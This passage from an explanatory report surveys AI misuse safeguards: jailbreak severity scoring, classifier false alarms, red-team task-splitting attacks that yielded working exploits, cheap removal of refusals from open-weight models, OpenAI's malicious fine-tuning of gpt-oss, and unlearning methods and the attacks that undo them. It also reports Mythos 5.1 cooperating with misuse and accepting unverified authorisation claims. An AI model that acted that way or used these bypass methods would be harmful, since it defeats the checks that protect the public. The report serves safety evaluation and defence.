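The sum of the four scores gives a level from CJS-0, "Informational", to CJS-4, "Critical". Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the result but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, if a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

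A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw at that time, so a jailbreak that let a model find it would have scored as severe. The same jailbreak would now get CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell, even though the model's behaviour would be identical.

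By this rule, the Amazon findings would probably also have scored CJS-0. The rule keeps developers from treating every odd answer as an emergency, but it makes the result depend heavily on the testers' choice of targets. If researchers try a broad, easy jailbreak only on flaws that weaker models can find, the capability gain is zero, and the scoring stops before anyone considers breadth. Reviewers could still raise the level, but only if they had reason to suspect the technique could do more. For a sound assessment, testers would try the technique on harder targets before scoring it.

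### The cost of false alarms

Filters that rarely miss an attack can still be wrong almost every time they fire, because attacks are rare. Take an invented example of 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 4% of the others:

- harmful sessions caught: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- harmless sessions flagged: 999,900 × 0.04 = 39,996
- share of flags that are correct: 99 ÷ (99 + 39,996) ≈ 0.25%, or about 1 in 400

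The safeguards miss only one harmful session but interrupt about 40,000 harmless ones. Catching that last harmful session would barely change the share of flags that are correct, while cutting the false alarm rate from 4% to 0.4% would raise it to about 1 in 41. With so few correct flags, closing an account after a single flag would mostly punish innocent people. Passing the request to a weaker model would harm them much less.

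The classifier in the example flags about 4% of sessions. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers all filtered subjects, including biology and hacking, and includes both false alarms and correct detections. If harmful use is as rare as in the example, nearly all the flagged sessions were harmless.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Mowshowitz argued that users should compare Fable with what they would otherwise have had, because without the strict filters Anthropic would not have released the model and they would have been using Opus all the time instead of about 5% of the time. This is a fair defence of the launch, but the 5% is an average, and the filters affect some users much more than others. A novelist may never trigger a filter, while a virologist may trigger one with most questions. Understanding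 AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged the filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model and illustrated this with the question "What is protein?"

In biology, part of the difficulty is that useful and dangerous research overlap. Anthropic cites captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Producing a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against. A sophisticated attacker can exploit this overlap by presenting dangerous work as ordinary research.

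Anthropic narrowed the biology filter in August to reduce false alarms. It checked that the new classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement doesn't include a miss rate, so outsiders can't judge how much protection, if any, Anthropic gave up.

### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

There is more evidence on this trade-off for hacking. To test Fable 5.1, Anthropic had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions from a sample of real cybersecurity traffic. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5. On a separate set of harmful examples, Fable 5.1's filters performed so well that the test could not measure any further improvement.

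Anthropic also reran its automated attacker, eight times per model, on a revised set of tasks that included stealing data in bulk and building software that copies itself. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5, so Anthropic appears to have reduced false alarms without making the filters easier to defeat. Two outside companies also had little success. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful answers to two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones.

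Mythos 5.1 built a full exploit in 98% of the Firefox trials, up from 88.4% for Mythos 5, while the fallback for hacking requests remained Opus 4.8. An attacker who gets past the filters therefore gains more than in June, so the remaining risk is greater even if the filters fail at the same rate.

The same applies to biology in the November models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a system card test in which people used Mythos 5.2 for research on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants, 13 said they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no submission to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Fable 5.2's biology filters therefore withhold a tool that saves researchers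 a lot of time but doesn't yet reliably produce workable plans.

### Attackers the tests leave out

A more accurate classifier may not stop users from splitting a harmful task into permitted requests, as Trajectory Labs' testers did with Fable 5.1. The testers spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. They never got a complete exploit from Fable alone, and the filters blocked requests that stated the goal. In ten sessions, they split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, which Anthropic's rules allow. Four of these sessions led to a working exploit, with the help of a second, less capable model that supplied the critical steps. The other six led to none.

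Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved comparable results unaided. If so, Fable added little, but Anthropic presents this as an expectation, not a test result. The harm in such cases comes from how someone combines the answers, which they may do on another company's service or their own computer. Anthropic's 30 days of stored conversations can reveal a pattern across requests to Claude, but not work done elsewhere.

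Real attackers may also have more time than the contracted testers, who worked for days. A criminal group or a state could keep trying for months and would have no reason to report a success. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them so slow and expensive to develop that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. That goal is realistic for a hosted model, since the new classifier was ready less than three weeks after the government acted on the Amazon report. But someone has to notice a jailbreak before it can be fixed, and an attacker who needs only one successful break-in may have finished by then.

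These tests of the filters do not cover an approved user who turns dishonest or a thief who takes over an approved user's account. The filters are lifted for approved users, so Anthropic depends partly on the model's own refusals, which are not always firm. In Anthropic's automated tests of behaviour, Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and was more willing to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify.

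## What happens to the safeguards once anyone can download the weights?

After Amazon's researchers got past Claude Fable 5's filters, Anthropic trained a new classifier in less than three weeks and applied it to every user. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot do this for downloaded copies, because its filters stay on its own servers. The main safeguard included in the download is refusal training, which researchers have removed for less than $200. The danger of an open-weight model therefore depends mostly on what it can do once it stops refusing. OpenAI tried to measure this by attacking its own model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in August 2025.

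### Safeguards that stay with the provider

Adam Hadley notes in CTC Sentinel (2026), West Point's counter-terrorism journal, that the developer of a closed model can see who is using it and for what. When someone runs a downloaded copy, the developer receives no data, so it has no requests to screen and no stored conversations to search for signs of an attack. The developer can publish a safety classifier alongside the weights, which helps businesses that want one, but an attacker can leave it switched off.

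OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that it avoids the term "system card" because other organisations will build the systems around the models. It warns that some of these organisations will need to add their own safeguards to match the protection in OpenAI's products.

Some monitoring remains possible when people use an open-weight model through a hosting company, which can run filters and close accounts. Muse Spark Open was available from seven hosting platforms on its release day, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). But a user blocked by one host can try another, or run the model at home. Meta's model runs on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, which are expensive, but some individuals can afford them. The smaller of the two gpt-oss models needs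 only 16 gigabytes.

People who test a model through a host can also mistake the filter's refusals for the model's. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared the model on Moonshot's service, which had a filter, with the official weights on another company's servers, which had none. Some refusals on Moonshot's service came from the filter, so a downloaded copy would not have them. The model also reasoned before answering in only one of the two set-ups, so the filter may not explain every difference in the results.

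Publishing weights can weaken the safeguards on closed models too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious actors may use an open-weight model to look for flaws in similar closed models. These flaws are harder to find through the closed models alone, because their providers control and monitor use.

### Why refusals are cheap to remove

Refusal training uses far less data than pre-training, and it doesn't have to erase what the model has learned about a subject. As *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains, the capabilities stay in the weights, so an attacker can remove the refusals with a little further training.

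Researchers have removed models' safeguards with little money or data. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews several of these experiments. One team undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Another needed only about 100 training examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 case in which ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough to compromise a model's safeguards. Ten examples are far too few to teach a model chemistry or hacking, so any ability it showed in those areas must have come from its earlier training.

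Fine-tuning on harmless data also sometimes weakens a model's refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may make it less safe without intending to.

These experiments used models that are now old, and developers might have since learned to make refusals more durable. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared five open-weight models with their predecessors and found that abliteration, the removal of a model's capacity to refuse, had not become uniformly harder. CTC Sentinel reported that abliterated models had almost no guardrails in a pilot test of terrorist misuse.

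The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. But they may not have to do it themselves. Wallace and colleagues, the OpenAI team that tested gpt-oss, say people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues against restricting open weights because the ten-example attack also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Restricting downloads would therefore leave the underlying weakness in place. The paper is right that fine-tuning services create a similar risk, but a company that runs one can respond to attacks. According to a 2024 report by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, the company can, for example, moderate the data customers send and include safety examples in the fine-tuning. It can also run its classifiers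 on the altered model's answers and close the customer's account. NTIA found that the measures it listed do not work reliably once a model's weights are widely available.

No change to the weights can make a restricted capability impossible to recover, because an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* therefore focuses on making recovery harder. Refusal training is so easy to undo that a developer should assume a determined attacker will do so.

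### OpenAI attacks its own model

Wallace and colleagues imagined a technically skilled attacker modifying gpt-oss, with good infrastructure for training models, the ability to gather specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can train a finished one much further. OpenAI simulated the attacker using its most effective training methods, which few real attackers could match.

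Computing costs alone might not stop such an attacker from training a model from scratch. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $4.2 million, which a seven-figure budget could cover. The more important barriers are probably expertise, data and the cost of failed experiments.

OpenAI first retrained the model to remove its refusals. Before retraining, the released model avoided unsafe answers about 98% to 99% of the time in tests with known jailbreaks. Afterward, it refused close to 0% of unsafe requests but kept its general ability on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model's resistance to jailbreaks is therefore a poor guide to whether its safeguards will survive changes to its weights.

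OpenAI then trained one copy of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. For biology, it taught the model to use web search better and added specialist data, some of which a novice could not have assembled.

For comparison, OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3, a closed model of its own. This stood in for what an attacker might get out of a closed model with jailbreaks or by splitting up requests. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" in biology, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, represented what people could already download. On OpenAI's four main biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss compared with experts and other models as follows:

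| Test | Against the expert baseline | Against o3 | Against the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | Above (baseline about 20%) | Below | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Practical knowledge that is obscure outside the field | Below (80%) | One point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory protocols | Below (54%) | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
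| Correcting errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | Below (36.4%) | Below | Clearly above all three |

The retrained model could supply a great deal of information but was weaker at diagnosing failed experiments. Extra training on that skill did not bring it up to expert level. This weakness matters because someone with little laboratory experience would need help most when a procedure failed.

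SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. SecureBio also tested the model by hand and on longer design tasks, and judged it less reliable and less thorough than o3.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach "High" in biology or hacking. OpenAI decided to publish the weights partly because of this conclusion and the small lead over other open models in biology.

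### How a zero became an above-expert score

The long-answer test in the table shows why it matters which version a developer tests. The test covers five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. The released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer, but after retraining it scored above the experts.

A test like this combines two quantities:

score = share of questions answered × accuracy on those answers

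Suppose a model would score 30% on a test if it answered every question. If it refuses them all, it scores 0, the same as a model that knows nothing about the subject. Someone who saw only the released model's score could not tell which of the two it was, although the refusing model becomes dangerous when an attacker removes its refusals.

OpenAI also improved the model's web searching and its ability in biology, so not all of the rise in the score came from removing refusals. But according to OpenAI, every version of gpt-oss trained to be helpful-only seemed able to put together information on all five stages. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement to the removal of refusals and to web browsing, so an attacker could achieve much of it without specialist biological data.

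The released model rarely refused on the other three tests in the table, because their questions resemble ordinary laboratory work. Its scores on those tests were therefore a fair guide to its ability without further training. Refusals distorted the result most on the test whose questions were closest to actual misuse, which is the kind of test a developer worried about attackers would most want to be accurate.

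### Little improvement at hacking

Retraining improved the model's hacking ability much less. OpenAI used capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable software to retrieve a hidden piece of text. It trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges, including high school and university ones, and kept the professional ones for the final test. The retrained model scored slightly higher on those than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored three percentage points below o3.

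OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. Without hints, every model scored 0% on all five. The paper implies that some attempts with hints succeeded, but the model card reports that none did.

The released model, gpt-oss, had never refused a request in the hacking tests, so removing its refusals could not raise its scores. Web access didn't help much either. The retrained model made no attempt to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures happened because the model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with its knowledge of hacking. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for long tasks in general, and further training on hacking contests did not fix these problems.

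Real attackers can try again when an attempt fails. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded, and estimated the effect of more attempts with this formula:

share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, k is the number of attempts, and α reflects how independent the attempts are. When α is 1, the attempts are fully independent, and when it is lower, later attempts tend to repeat earlier mistakes. For example, if p were 5% and α were 0.5, 100 attempts would be worth only 10 independent ones. They would solve about 40% of challenges, compared with over 99% if all 100 were independent.

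OpenAI estimated from its results that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. An attacker searching public code for flaws on a private computer could make that many, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live network would be more likely to give the attacker away.

### How far the result can be trusted

Before release, OpenAI had its method checked by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked highly urgent. In response, it added the test with unpublished protocols, whose answers a model could not have found online. It declined a recommendation to let the model, in every test, make several attempts and pick the best one, because it expected little benefit. In its own trials on the hacking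 tasks, such methods never added more than four percentage points.

A bigger weakness is that OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not the rival open models, and gave gpt-oss web access in tests where the rivals had none. The study compares the worst case for one model with something closer to ordinary use of the others. Retraining would probably have raised the rivals' scores too, so gpt-oss may have added even less to what attackers could already download than the study found. But for the same reason, the study underestimates how dangerous the open models of 2025 already were.

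Another limitation is that the comparison with o3 measured only capability. gpt-oss was mostly less capable, but an attacker who used o3 had to deal with OpenAI's monitoring and could lose the account. Some attackers may find a weaker model that nobody monitors more useful than a stronger one that might expose them.

OpenAI may also have missed some of gpt-oss's capabilities. Its training data for hacking included no real flaws unknown to the software's makers, and its models worked with fairly simple tools. Wallace and colleagues accept that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers can also keep working on the same weights for years, using tools that did not exist when OpenAI ran its tests, so a worst-case estimate made before release becomes less reliable with time. The developer cannot withdraw the model if the estimate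 proves too low.

Newer open models have since overtaken the ones in the study. In July 2026, British and American government testers ran Moonshot's Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model got through 17 of the 32 steps on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking a month earlier, reached step 11 on average.

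OpenAI tested gpt-oss on different ranges, so the scores are not directly comparable. But gpt-oss failed even the easy ones, while Kimi K3 could sometimes carry out a long attack from start to finish. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Their range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts. Kimi K3 was also well behind the leading closed models, which reached step 28.5 on average with their filters switched off. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program on ExploitBench, the set of Chrome flaws that Anthropic used to test Fable 5's filters, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

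Open models have also improved at the kind of work gpt-oss failed at. In December, Amazon (2026) published comparisons alongside its open-weight model, Ergo. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 63.3% and Ergo 46.2%. GPT-5.5, the closed model OpenAI based its restricted Cyber version on in May, scored 13.1%. Terminal-Bench is not a hacking test, but it requires a model to manage its tools and finish a task. OpenAI's finding that further training barely improved hacking may not hold for models that are better at these skills.

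### What developers test before release

Kimi K3's safeguards blocked none of the offensive work in the government tests, so an attacker would have had little need to remove its refusals for tasks like these. The agencies do not report retraining the model, so their results show what it could do largely as released. A skilled attacker with the weights might make it more capable.

The agencies published their assessment on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model as a service and four days before the company's deadline for publishing the weights. TechInformed, a trade publication, reported that Moonshot then released them. The agencies ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted.

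Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because it was going to publish the weights. Meta reports strong safeguards in every risk category it measured, and found that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's safety framework. Extra refusal training should help prevent misuse by ordinary users and people who copy jailbreaks. It helps against someone who alters the weights only to the extent that it makes the refusals harder to remove. Meta's announcement does not mention malicious fine-tuning and refers readers to the model card for detailed results.

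Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, releases its models in stages. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) commits the company to choosing the most open option that the evidence supports. In November, the company first offered Inkling 2 Small with closed weights through Tinker, its service for using and fine-tuning models. It planned to publish the full weights a week later, once outside testers had finished their safety tests (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). By 1 December, Amazon was listing Inkling 2 Small as an open-weight model.

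If a developer offers fine-tuning through a hosted service before releasing the weights, testers could find out how easily retraining removes the model's refusals while the company can still delay the release. A week is enough to repeat the cheap attacks on refusals, but it gives testers little time to imitate the well-funded attacker in OpenAI's study.

To apply the worst-case standard in Z.AI's framework, a developer must try to retrain the model, with enough skill and computing power to make the attempt realistic. OpenAI could use the same staff and methods that had built gpt-oss. A smaller developer may not be able to imitate a better-funded attacker, and would need outside help to find out what that attacker could achieve.

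## Can a dangerous capability be removed after training?

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model's weights, and anyone who downloads the weights can recover it with a little retraining. Since 2024, researchers have tried to remove the knowledge itself from trained models, an approach called unlearning. These methods can lower a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge almost to the level of guessing. But when other researchers retrained such models, most of the knowledge usually came back. The main exception is a method that copies an unlearned model's behaviour into a fresh network, and its best results so far come from very small models.

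### Three aims and their tests

A developer may want a model to stop showing a capability, or may want the capability gone from the weights. It may also accept that traces remain, as long as restoring the capability would cost an attacker a lot. Each aim needs a different test:

| Aim | Test | A good result |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the capability | Ask the model directly, then try jailbreaks | The model does no better than guessing |
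| Erase it | Retrain the model on some of the removed facts and ask about the others | The other facts do not come back |
| Make it costly to restore | Retrain the model on the removed subject and measure the effort | Recovery takes as long as teaching a model that never knew the subject |

A model that only refuses can pass the first test, but it fails the other two.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define erasure exactly:

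I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the unguessable answer to a question such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. θ is the model's weights after training, and U(θ) is its weights after unlearning. The mutual information, I, measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero only if the weights reveal nothing about which year is correct.

Most of the experiments use 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, hacking and chemistry from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The questions cover expert knowledge close to dangerous information, because publishing the dangerous information itself would help attackers. To check that these questions are a good substitute, Li and colleagues also tested a model on 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to release. The model scored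 about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

### Scrambling the model's response to a topic

The same paper introduced RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, which became the standard method for later researchers to test and improve on. A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called activations, which the next layer uses. RMU retrains the model so that dangerous text produces meaningless activations while other text produces the usual ones. It does this by making the following total, called the loss, as small as possible:

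loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

forget loss = average over dangerous text of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over harmless text of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

- t is a token in the text.
- M_updated(t) is the list of activations for that token at one chosen layer of the model under training.
- M_frozen(t) is the same list in an untouched copy of the model.
- u is a random direction, chosen once at the start, and c sets how large the activations should become.
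- ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers.
- α sets how much weight to give to preserving other knowledge.

The forget loss shrinks as the activations for dangerous text approach c·u, which is the same for every token and so carries no information about the text. Li and colleagues also found that later layers have difficulty processing very large activations. The retain loss penalises any change in how the model handles harmless text, in this case Wikipedia articles.

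The unlearning method RMU cut the biology score of Yi-34B, an open-weight model, from 75.3% to 30.7% and its hacking score from 49.7% to 29.0%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. An automated jailbreak got answers from the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, or seven hours.

These results are good evidence of suppression. But RMU changes only three layers, and Li and colleagues acknowledged that it may obscure knowledge more than remove it. They focused mainly on hosted models, whose provider can repeat the unlearning after a customer fine-tunes the model. They did not claim that RMU would withstand retraining by someone who had downloaded the weights.

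Circuit breakers, from a paper later in 2024, also act on activations. According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the method trains small add-on modules at several layers. For harmful text, the modules turn the activations at right angles to their original direction, which is meant to scramble what they encode. For harmless text, they keep the activations as they were.

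*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), the original paper, also considers monitoring the model's activations without changing them and stopping its answer when harmful ones appear. The probe in Claude Fable's filters works in a similar way. Someone running a downloaded model could switch off such a monitor, whereas circuit breakers are part of the weights.

### Hidden or erased?

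Retraining a model on knowledge it was made to unlearn may teach it that knowledge again, so the retraining can't show whether the knowledge was still there. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using facts that reveal nothing about each other, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They made Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 628 of them and then asked it about 157 others. If the model could answer those, the information must have remained in its weights after the unlearning.

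They tried three methods: RMU, training the model to find the correct text unlikely, and training it on wrong answers. They measured the result as a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate for knowledge from the model's first training was at least 88% with every method, when each method was set to reduce the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%.

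This ratio can overstate how much knowledge returned, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scored 70% on a four-option test, a model with no trace of the facts would still score about 25%, a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%. The model would then have regained about four-fifths of its advantage over guessing, and so most of the knowledge.

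Retraining recovered much of the target knowledge even when the unlearning method RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on other subjects fell to 25%. RMU did more lasting damage to knowledge of those other subjects, which it was supposed to preserve, than to the target knowledge.

Deeb and Roger found one exception. When they first taught the model invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Newly learned knowledge may be easier to remove, so experiments that use it can make unlearning look more effective than it is. Passing the test also would not prove that the facts were erased, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, and retraining on some facts might then not reveal the rest.

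Later work also suggests that unlearning is easy to reverse. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had suppressed. The survey concludes that existing unlearning methods are not meaningfully more robust than refusal training. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless tasks can also undo unlearning by accident, and researchers still do not understand well why unlearned models are so fragile.

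Part of the explanation, according to the survey, is that some methods leave the model appearing to have forgotten, but any small change to the weights brings the knowledge back. Researchers have responded by training models to behave the same when their weights shift slightly. This helps against light retraining, but in the distillation study described below, its protection also weakened considerably under longer retraining.

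### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to prepare a model for retraining in advance. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that has already gone through ordinary unlearning. It then repeats the following steps 750 times:

1. Simulate attackers who retrain copies of the model for 64 steps.
2. Measure how well the attacked copies predict dangerous text.
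3. Adjust the original model's weights so that the same attacks would leave the copies less certain about such text.
4. Correct any changes in how the model handles harmless text.

In symbols, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise:

λ_TR × average over simulated attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is large when the attacked copy makes confident predictions about dangerous text, L_retain is large when the model has lost useful knowledge, and the two λ values set the balance between them. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried making the attacker's predictions as wrong as possible. The model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. Making the predictions uncertain worked throughout the simulated attack.

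They then ran up to 26 attacks on each model, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 3 8B, with "other knowledge" measured on unrelated MMLU subjects before any attack:

| Subject and method | Dangerous knowledge before attacks | Average after attacks | Other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, no unlearning | 70.5 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| Biology, RMU | 31.2 | 64.9 | 65.8 |
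| Biology, TAR | 28.1 | 35.2 | 54.7 |
| Hacking, no unlearning | 46.4 | 46.4 | 68.2 |
| Hacking, RMU | 29.5 | 42.2 | 66.8 |
| Hacking, TAR | 23.6 | 28.6 | 60.7 |

RMU and TAR looked similar before the attacks, but afterwards RMU had lost most of its effect and TAR had kept most of it. However, TAR removed much more of the model's other knowledge, an average of 10.6 percentage points across biology, chemistry and hacking.

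An attacker can try many attacks on an open-weight model and keep the best result, so an average over 26 attacks is the wrong measure. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that some kinds of retraining broke TAR.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that even the attacks TAR had resisted could succeed. They repeated three of the original attacks five times each, using the original code and changing only the random elements of training. The best run of each attack brought the biology score above 60%, close to the score before unlearning. The original paper had reported two of the three as complete failures, but an attacker would have needed only a few more runs to succeed.

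Qi and colleagues also found that a low score can depend on how the tester asks the questions. The first released TAR model scored about 25% in biology with the standard question format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues used its normal chat format and read its full answers. The training data meant to preserve useful knowledge had mistakenly included some biology material. After this test, Tamirisa and colleagues independently released a corrected model trained without that material. The corrected model didn't have this weakness, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

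It had also lost abilities that have nothing to do with biology:

| Test | Original model | After TAR for biology |
|---|---|---|
| General academic knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Short programming tasks (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (Sorry-Bench) | 22.2% | 32.2% |

TAR ruined the model for much ordinary work, as the maths and programming scores show. Judged by MMLU alone, the loss looks large but tolerable. The model also became more willing to answer other harmful requests (last row), which shows that training to remove one danger can weaken the refusals that protect against others.

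Qi and colleagues quote an early claim that TAR could withstand 5,000 steps of retraining. The current version of the TAR paper claims hundreds of steps, and thanks several of the critics for useful discussions. The paper still showed that a developer can make some attacks less reliable. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their 2025 comparison because it takes a lot of computing power, is delicate to train and damages unrelated abilities.

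### Tougher tests in 2026

The largest recent comparison, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), covers refusals rather than erased knowledge, but it includes versions of the same defences. It tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with special defences such as circuit breakers and TAR, against nine kinds of attack. It tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, and scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied.

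An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because careless retraining can damage a model. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18% when the search aimed only for harmful answers. A model damaged this much may comply with harmful requests but give answers that are of little use to an attacker.

Even with this condition, at least one attack raised each model's harmfulness score above 0.74. The TAR model's highest score was 0.12 lower than that of the same model without a defence. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of this gap came from answers that weren't in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers.

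Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves and found that none withstood a full-strength attack. Some worked against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. A defence like this could help when a business accidentally includes some harmful material in its training data, but it would do little against someone who sets out to make the model harmful.

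Most of these models were small, with at most 8 billion weights. Retraining worked about as well in early trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights, so size alone does not seem to protect a model.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the resistance of the best unlearning methods at several hundred training steps when outside teams test them. Hossain and colleagues note that papers proposing new defences often report thousands or tens of thousands of steps. Researchers who test their own defence may stop looking for attacks too early, so outside tests deserve more weight.

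The number of steps is also an incomplete measure. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that someone running a downloaded model may not need to retrain it, because changing its prompts or activations during use takes far fewer resources. A defence that greatly increased the resources needed for retraining could still fail against these methods. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the technical reports for most leading open-weight models do not include tests of how well the models resist tampering.

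### Copying the model into a fresh network

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested why suppressed knowledge comes back so easily. They trained a small model on English and Korean and tried to remove the Korean. For comparison, they trained an identical network on English alone. They then taught the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave nearly identical outputs.

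When Lee and colleagues retrained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. Its weights still held knowledge of Korean that its outputs no longer showed, so the unlearning was perfect only if judged by outputs.

A third network, which started from random weights and imitated the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. In this kind of distillation, the new network can copy only what appears in the old one's outputs, so it doesn't acquire suppressed knowledge.

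In practice, a developer has no perfect model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning to suppress the model's Korean and then distilled the result into a new network. Korean was much harder to restore in this network than in the unlearned model, and in some cases nearly as hard as teaching it to a model that had never been trained on Korean.

Training a fresh network is expensive, so they also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation:

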